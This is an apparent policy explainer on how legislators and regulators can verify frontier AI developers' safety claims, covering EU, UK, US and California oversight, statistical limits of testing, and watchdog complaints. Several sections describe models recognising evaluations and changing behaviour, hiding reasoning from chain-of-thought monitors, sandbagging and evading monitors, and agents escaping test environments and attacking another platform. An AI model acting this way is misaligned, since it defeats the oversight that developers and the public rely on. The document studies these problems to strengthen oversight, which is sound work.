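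According to CSIS, Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software flaws led the White House to consider a government review of the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary review. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a company with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

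California may go further. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations, which the Governor announced, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The agency calls for "independent" testing, so private organisations might do the work under state standards instead of state employees. The Legislature would still have to turn the plan into law.

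In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training.

| Arrangement | Can a company refuse? | Who does the examining? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Not without risking a fine | The office or experts it appoints | Powers in force since August |
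| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | The institute's own staff | Operating by agreement |
| US federal review | Yes | Federal testers | Voluntary |
| California agency's plan | No | Independent testers, under state standards | Recommendation |
| Amodei's plan | No | Evaluators inside the laboratory, and outside testers | Proposal |

An evaluator inside the laboratory could see things that a visiting tester would miss. If the developer in the invented example ran a second biological test and the model failed it, an evaluator who attended the weekly meetings might well hear about it, even if a visitor who tested the finished model for three weeks did not.

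An evaluator could come to think like the company's staff. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, limits how many years an inspector can spend at one site. Amodei's company would also be among those inspected, so a legislature should look closely at who would choose and pay the evaluators, and whether they could report to officials without the company's approval.

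### States or the federal government

The Trump administration wants a single national framework that overrides state AI laws it considers burdensome. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court. California's plan would therefore face opposition from the administration as well as from companies.

Access to classified information is a good reason to prefer federal testers. A tester may need such information to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and state officials cannot see it without federal permission. One national team would also save developers from repeating much the same test in California, New York and Illinois.

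But a government tester's knowledge does not help much if a company can decline the test. Governor Newsom accused the federal government of leaving AI regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". A state legislator would also learn little from a classified test. If the questions and scores were secret, the legislator might learn only that the model passed, with no way to check the result. The legislator would have to trust the federal tester instead of the company, though the tester has less to gain from a false answer.

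Much of the work does not require classified information. A state inspector with access to the company's records could confirm the details of a biological test, and federal experts could then judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. This division seems sensible, but it requires both governments to have the power to make companies cooperate. Neither government would have that power if Congress overrode the state laws and left the federal review voluntary.

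The US government can also obstruct foreign inspectors. According to CSIS, on June 12, 2026, it barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A similar order could stop European examiners from testing an American model, whatever the AI Act requires.

### How many people would it take?

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Legislators who cannot evaluate a model themselves can still ask about staffing at the agency responsible for doing so.

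If one thorough examination takes six people three months, a staff of 36 could complete 24 a year, provided they did nothing else, such as reading the replies of more than 30 companies. The office would have to leave many models unexamined even if there were only 103 by the end of 2028, the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, who could complete just over 100 examinations a year at the same rate.

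The UK institute has more resources for testing than the EU's safety unit, although the EU unit has stronger legal powers. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is more than twice the EU unit's entire staff.

The American state agencies start with much less expertise. SB 53 does not require California's Office of Emergency Services to employ a set number of AI specialists, and the Illinois agency, like California's, deals mainly with disasters. New York put its new office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers, so its staff at least have colleagues who know how to inspect unwilling companies. A handful of people could process the filings in any of these states, but they could not run a testing programme like Britain's.

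Fees on developers, like those in Illinois, could pay for more testers and inspectors. If a state with five large developers hired ten specialists at $400,000 each, including equipment, the fees would average $800,000 per developer, a little less than Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate audit to cost.

A full institute would cost more. At $1.30 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $86 million, or roughly $17 million for each of the five companies. That would be 3.4 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but less than 0.1 percent for one with $20 billion. A state could divide the bill according to revenue, or several states could share one team.

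Money alone may not keep government testers and inspectors in their jobs. Ziosi and colleagues list 18 writers and advisers on their guide to SB 53, with notes showing that six have new employers. One went to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and the other three to a grant-maker and a research institute.

Staff moves between government and developers spread expertise, and an inspector who has worked at a developer knows where to look. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. The European regulation does not stop an outside expert from joining a developer after an examination. A legislature could require a waiting period, but the agency might struggle to hire if the period were too long.

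### What the official tests missed at Volkswagen

A company can defeat a government test without tampering with the instruments, as Volkswagen did. American officials measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that the manufacturer knew in advance. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015. The software turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

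By the spring of 2013, these cars had been passing official tests for more than four years. That spring, engineers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit called the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen's emissions reached 35 times the limit, although both Volkswagens had met it on laboratory rollers. The BMW mostly met the limit on the road too, so the engineers could not easily blame the instruments or the driving for the Volkswagen's result.

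The official laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly but wrongly assumed that a car would behave the same way elsewhere. An AI company may also know details of a government test, such as its date and some of its questions. It could train a model to refuse those questions but still answer similar ones. This can also happen unintentionally, for example if published test questions end up in the training data. The overseer could then learn little from a good score about how the model responds to new questions.

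Government testers can write new questions for each test and keep them secret, which the European power to switch off a company's logs makes easier. They can also test the version that customers use, through an ordinary account that the company does not know belongs to an inspector. The Commission cannot use its formal power for such a surprise test, because its request for access must state the purpose, the reasons and a deadline.

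Secret shopping cannot test unreleased models that a company uses internally, though, because outsiders cannot buy them. An evaluator working inside the laboratory might be the closest substitute.

The Volkswagen case only partly supports having government do the checking, because a university team found the discrepancy that official testers had missed. But Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems, and admitted to the software only after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The European Commission can put similar pressure on an AI developer by keeping a model off the market. California, New York and Illinois have not given their agencies that power.

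## The case that safety claims cannot yet be verified

European examiners can ask for a model's weights, write their own questions and stop the company from watching. Some researchers doubt that even these powers would settle the most important safety claims. They think the testing methods themselves are too weak, even if the company is honest and the examiner is an expert.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this argument most fully in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that testers can learn a lot by watching what a model does, such as whether it can carry out a particular task or treats demographic groups differently. But they argue that testers cannot use this method to show that a model has no hidden objectives, that it will not escape its developer's control, or that its most dangerous abilities stay within a limit. They call an assurance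 "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not support the claim.

### What the laws ask about

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists three kinds of incident that the term covers. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, a model causes catastrophic harm while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The first depends mainly on what the model can do. The other two also depend on what it would do if it had the chance, which is harder to test.

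Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, codes and guidelines with what outside testers can check, and found none whose claims outsiders could fully verify. They give SB 53 their worst rating. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit and questionnaire, does best because tests can settle most of the claims it involves.

Parts of this comparison are shaky. Seth and Sankarapu say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. This was one of only four entries they checked against the legal text. A company can also comply with the act by accurately summarising an assessment that proves little. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that complying with a law is different from verifying a claim, and their main point does not depend on the ratings. A legislator who reads "we found no sign that the model would evade our control" will probably feel reassured, and needs to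 know whether any test could justify that reassurance.

### "The model can" and "the model cannot"

A tester can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once. This takes some care, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer or cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts at cheating in its own tests of what models can do, and considers its count a minimum. But a tester can repeat the task, inspect the work and rule out luck.

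"The model cannot" has no equivalent proof. If a tester tries 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeeds, the model may lack the ability, or it may give such help once in a thousand attempts. Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous answer on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time:

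(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 test runs, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers at about 3/300, or 1 percent. A model that gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100 runs on average would still pass this test about one time in 20, and a model that does so in 1 of every 1,000 would pass about 74 percent of the time.

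| Runs with no dangerous answer | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous answers at that rate in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero. But a legislator's aide can work out the limit without knowing any biology if the company publishes the number of runs. If a system card reports only that testers "observed no harmful outputs", the aide cannot tell whether they tried 30 times or 3,000. The company could publish that number without revealing anything dangerous.

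The rule assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 questions and asked each one ten times. If the model tends to answer a repeated question the same way, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit is close to 10 percent.

The test also has to resemble real use. A malicious user will keep trying, and if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. Such users may also find more effective questions than the testers did.

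In the invented example, the company says its model is "below our High threshold" for help with biological weapons, which is a claim about what the model cannot do. A claim that the model has reached the threshold deserves more trust, because an outsider can confirm it with a few successful runs.

### When more tests may not help

Running more tests narrows the plausible range for how often a model does something, but it may not help at all with detecting a hidden objective, the problem Seth and Sankarapu emphasize most. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so even an expert with the complete record could not tell them apart.

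Whether this makes the tests worthless depends on how well the model conceals its objective. Suppose an examiner starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one passes with probability *h*. After a pass, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9)

If a model with a hidden objective would always conceal it, *h* is 1, and passing the test leaves the chance of a hidden objective at 10 percent. If such a model would reveal it half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5 percent, and if it would do so nine times in ten, to about 1 percent. Passing tests of behaviour can therefore be evidence against a hidden objective, but not proof that there is none. But nobody knows *h* for a new model, and it will be close to 1 if the model can recognise a test and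 adjust its behaviour.

### Can models recognise a test?

Models can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. When one test and one real conversation were chosen at random, the models scored the test higher between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's earlier ones, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

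Li and colleagues asked the models to look for tests, so their study doesn't show that models do so unprompted, but there is some evidence that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26 percent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations.

Recognising a test damages it only if recognition changes what the model does, and the results on this conflict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, reports an experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. The share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only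 from 57 to 53 percent. The writer calls the work "very tentative" and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments.

A week earlier, two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), had reported almost the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring substantially changed its success rate, which rose if the description was right and fell if it was wrong.

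These findings may be compatible, because peralice's line also revealed roughly what the task measured. If so, a model that suspects a test is less of a problem than one that correctly guesses its purpose. Other work gives no simple rule either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that a model's saying it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which researchers directly altered models' awareness of a test, and the effect varied in size and direction between models.

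An overseer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better under examination. A long list of clean runs may also contain little information. If a model recognised 90 percent of 300 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. Those 30 clean runs would support an upper limit of about 10 percent on its rate of dangerous answers in those conditions, instead of the 1 percent that 300 would support, and the testers would not know which 30 to count.

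### Written reasoning is a weaker guide than it was

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Examiners can read it to catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected the test, since the model may reveal this in its reasoning. OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought do far better than monitors that see only a model's actions and final answers.

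*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a technical reason why a model's written reasoning is informative. In the usual design of these models, the longest sequences of computation have to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. A model that needs many steps to solve a problem therefore has to write some of them down. When a problem takes fewer steps, the model can do the work internally, and there may be nothing for an examiner to read.

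Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measures this ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's results, no model in the earlier tests got beyond problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a mathematics problem is an imperfect stand-in for planning something harmful, but 40 minutes is enough time for a lot of planning.

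Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. This is still difficult for them when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Official assessments changed quickly during 2026. In March, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" but warned that this might not last. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on features of current models that were likely to erode. The experts disagreed about how much weight to give tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found many of these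 features weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

A legislator should therefore be careful with a system card that says, "We read the model's reasoning and found no sign of deception." Such a statement was better evidence in 2025 than it is now, even if the company reads the reasoning just as carefully.

### Looking inside the model

If behaviour and written reasoning aren't enough, an examiner could look at the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu want testers to include this evidence in voluntary pre-release testing. One tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, such as those that accompany deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

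That result is impressive, but the probe would be hard to use on its own. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false. An examiner would need another way to tell which alarms were real. A probe may also respond to something that tends to accompany deception rather than to deception itself, which Seth and Sankarapu regard as the strongest objection to their proposal. They would combine probes with experiments in which researchers alter parts of the model and observe the effect, and with comparisons of the model before and after its safety training.

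When they wrote in May, outside testers mostly lacked the access this work requires. The European Commission's new powers have since made access a smaller obstacle in Europe than method. They consider part of their plan feasible today, for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They call some of the same work on models with more than 405 billion parameters "aspirational", at least inside the secure computing environments that would protect the company's secrets.

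Other researchers would leave a model's objectives unverified and use limits and monitors to keep the risk low even if those objectives are bad. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this is useful, but it does not show what the model's objectives are, and AISI's findings suggest that the monitors are getting less reliable. Defenders of testing also point to aviation and medicine, where regulators approve products without certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Nobody has a comparable description of the conditions a frontier model will meet or the ways it can fail.

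### Ask for less, or allow less

People who accept that some safety claims are unverifiable draw opposite conclusions. One is that the law should stop asking for such claims. If the methods that Seth and Sankarapu propose don't work, they would have governments narrow what developers are asked to substantiate. *The Evaluation Differential* similarly proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. An auditor might report that a model refused to help in a certain kind of test, and make no claim about situations that the model would not mistake for a test.

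A narrower claim is more honest and easier to enforce, but it gives the public less information. The risk that a model evades its developer's control is no smaller when the company no longer has to write about it. A law that required only checkable facts could leave the most serious dangers out of the official record, and legislators might take the omission as a sign of safety.

The opposite conclusion is that a company shouldn't be free to release a model, or perhaps even to build it, unless it can show the model is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does. But the standard of proof has to be set carefully. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in a million requests, testers would need about 3 million independent runs without a dangerous answer. No number of runs would rule out a hidden objective that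 the model concealed perfectly. A legislature that demanded proof that such dangers were absent would in effect ban every new frontier model, and should say so if it intends a ban.

Some critics want a narrower restriction that protects the evidence examiners still have. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI's abilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objects to a technique OpenAI was reportedly exploring that would make models reveal less of their thinking. A rule against such techniques would be more practical than requiring proof of safety, because an inspector could look for them in the company's training records. The rule would still need a workable definition of the banned techniques, since models can also get better at unwritten reasoning by becoming more capable.

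### Are claims about conduct any easier?

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that legislators have options besides accepting unverifiable promises or imposing a ban. Examiners can confirm who tested a model, for how long, and who approved its release, even if nobody can confirm that the model is safe. They have long experience of checking such facts about people and documents in banks, hospitals and factories.

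The reply holds for many claims, but not for all of them:

| Claim about conduct | What could confirm it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "An outside firm tested the model for three weeks" | The firm's own statement, the contract, the access logs | Whether the firm asked good questions |
| "The testers made 3,000 runs" | The test logs | Whether the model recognised the test |
| "The head of safety approved the release on June 2" | A signed and dated decision | Whether the decision was wise |
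| "No other test gave a worse result" | No single record | Whether the company is withholding one |

The last claim has the same weakness as "the model cannot". A log can prove that a test took place, but an examiner who finds no log of a second test may have looked in the wrong place. A company that can choose which tests to report can make almost any model look safe. For example, if a model fails half of all tests of a certain kind, a company that runs five of them independently and reports only the best will have a passing result to publish 97 percent of the time.

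Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings, and only the highest of their four audit levels could rule out serious deception. Seth and Sankarapu's plan addresses part of this problem. Someone independent of the contract would set the minimum pass marks before the test, and the outside verifier would have to publish the outcome even if the model failed. This would stop a company from hiding the verifier's results, but not the results of earlier tests by its own staff.

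Good conduct also doesn't guarantee a safe model. A company might hire excellent testers, give them three months, publish everything and still release a model with an objective that nobody knew how to detect. Volkswagen's cars passed properly conducted official tests for years. A company's conduct is better evidence of negligence than of safety. If the company gave its testers two days, or released the model before they had finished, even a legislator who doesn't understand the test has good reason to distrust the result.

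A fact about conduct can also show the limits of the science. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document recording that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. A legislator could confirm that refusal with one phone call, and could reasonably ask why the company felt able to draw a conclusion when the evaluator did not.

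## Do published documents let outsiders catch a misleading claim?

Supporters of published self-assessments expect journalists, rivals and campaigners to compare what a company promised with what it did. People who want auditors or inspectors reply that outsiders see only what the company chose to publish. Outsiders have made enough of these comparisons since 2025 to show what they can catch and tend to miss.

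Many of the comparisons come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog for the AI industry. It keeps a public dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and of apparent breaches.

### Late and missing reports

Outsiders caught the earliest cases by doing little more than checking dates. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the company set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version, and that the Midas Project noticed when xAI missed it. xAI published a fuller framework in August. Because the promise was voluntary, no authority could act on the delay.

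Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before it published the model's safety report, and UK parliamentarians publicly challenged the company over the delay. To identify the delay, they only had to compare the release dates of the model and the report. Their challenge had no legal force, but it shows that legislators can do this kind of check themselves.

Outsiders can easily see when a safety report is missing, but they learn nothing about the model from its absence. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, answered critics by saying that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but that he gave no details of the results. Outsiders could not check his claim about the tests.

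California now requires a transparency report by the day of release, so a delay like Google's could be a violation there.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first major complaint under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for classifying dangerous abilities, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

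The Preparedness Framework tied High cybersecurity risk to special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework alongside the card and concluded that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before release. In the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites page 29 of the card, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the card's introduction would have got the opposite impression.

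OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy of this kind.

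The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if a company finds its own rules unclear, it should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

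A lay reader can assess what the framework required, because that depends on the meaning of a sentence and courts decide such questions every day, but not whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself could not measure reliably. OpenAI's reading of the framework therefore turned a promise that outsiders could check into one that depended on the company's own judgement.

The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

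### The Astra complaint, column by column

The second complaint concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and names as its safety framework under SB 53. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing risk.

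In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no risk tier and had no section for any of the four dangers. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. This omission was notable because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

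OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The complaint needs no technical test, so a legislator's aide could check it by placing the framework beside OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What OpenAI wrote in the framework | What it published about Astra | What the aide can conclude |
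|---|---|---|
| It estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control | Tests of alignment and monitoring, but no section on loss of control | The promised estimate is missing, unless OpenAI counts these tests as the estimate |
| It uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No tiers | OpenAI can say that tiers were not practicable; the aide can ask why |
| Cyber tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | "Critical" under the other framework, with a very similar description | Astra probably belongs in tier 3 |
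| Loss-of-control tier 2: works at about the level of a human expert and can "reliably evade detection" | Astra can hide deliberate underperformance and "sometimes" evades monitors when told to | Unclear, because "sometimes" may fall short of "reliably" |
| Its approach to manipulation is still "exploratory", with no numbered tiers | No tier | No broken promise |
| It publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting" at launch | A system card on the day of release | On time, but the aide may have to look for other reports too |

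After the comparison, the complaint about tiers looks weaker than the headline suggests. OpenAI hedged its promise to use tiers, never expressly promised to publish them, and set none for manipulation. The missing cyber tier also hides little, because a reader can infer it.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger, and it does not depend on tiers. OpenAI wrote without qualification that it estimates this risk. It also wrote that it puts the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model, and that this is the transparency report California requires. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a summary of those results. If OpenAI estimated Astra's risk of loss of control, readers should be able to find the result. If it did not, its description of its own process was wrong for its most capable model.

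OpenAI could answer that the card does include the result, in different terms. For example, the company reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. An official would have to decide whether such evidence amounts to an estimate of severity and probability, which takes patience and legal judgement but not the ability to test a model.

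The card also has a dated change log, which makes later edits easier to follow. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. It also removed a chart comparing metrics, "to reduce confusion". To see that chart, a reader needs a copy saved before September 9. Risk tiers do not appear in any log entry up to September 29, two weeks after the complaint became public.

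### Cases where outsiders had to infer what happened

In other cases, outsiders found reason to ask a good question in the published documents, but not the answer. Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on February 12, 2026. The update scored 84.6 percent on a well-known reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked where they were.

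A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. After a further question, Google added that more safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is plausible, but only Google's records could confirm it.

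This mainly took persistence. Anyone could see that the score had more than doubled, but someone had to keep asking questions until the answers changed. A legislative committee could do this at least as well as a non-profit, because a committee is harder for a company to ignore.

xAI's case was simpler because the company had published a number. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. One such score proves nothing, although Gujarat's corrupt auditors also produced readings just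 inside the legal limit.

Nobody could have made either comparison if xAI had promised only "appropriate honesty testing". The number of complaints against a company is therefore a poor measure of its conduct, because it also depends on how specific the company's promises are.

### Two frameworks, one of them binding

A company can also keep its detailed promises separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

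Since May OpenAI has also had two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. If it released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires, it could argue that SB 53 binds it only to the Frontier Governance Framework. A false public statement about those safeguards might still break the law, but a prosecutor could find it harder to rely on OpenAI's duty to comply with its own framework. An aide should therefore first ask which document the company treats as its framework under SB 53.

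A reasonable argument for keeping a separate voluntary policy is that a company may want to try out commitments it is not yet sure it can meet, and might otherwise not publish them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, also said that strict rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a precise promise makes it easier to catch a company breaking its rules but also gives the company more reason to slant the test result that triggers them.

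### What a subpoena found

The most serious accusation of 2026 followed a cyberattack and did not start with someone comparing documents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November for misleading and endangering the public. In July, OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the office, OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

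The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested such models under strict control but did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number nobody could have worked out from a framework or a system card.

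The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The case suggests how published documents can help even when they do not expose a problem. OpenAI's public assurances gave the Attorney General a record of what the company had claimed, while the evidence of what it did came from a victim and from the company's answers to investigators, which the office says were badly incomplete.

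### What the scores measure

Watchdogs choose which cases to pursue, so their findings cannot show how companies compare. A comparison requires applying the same criteria to every company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see what it was based on.

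The total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scores 80 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 80, each averages 50, but the peer ceiling is 80.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
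|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. A legislature could require such practices without waiting for advances in AI testing. The peer ceiling also supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal to base minimum standards on the best of what companies already promise, since every practice in the ceiling appears in at least one company's framework.

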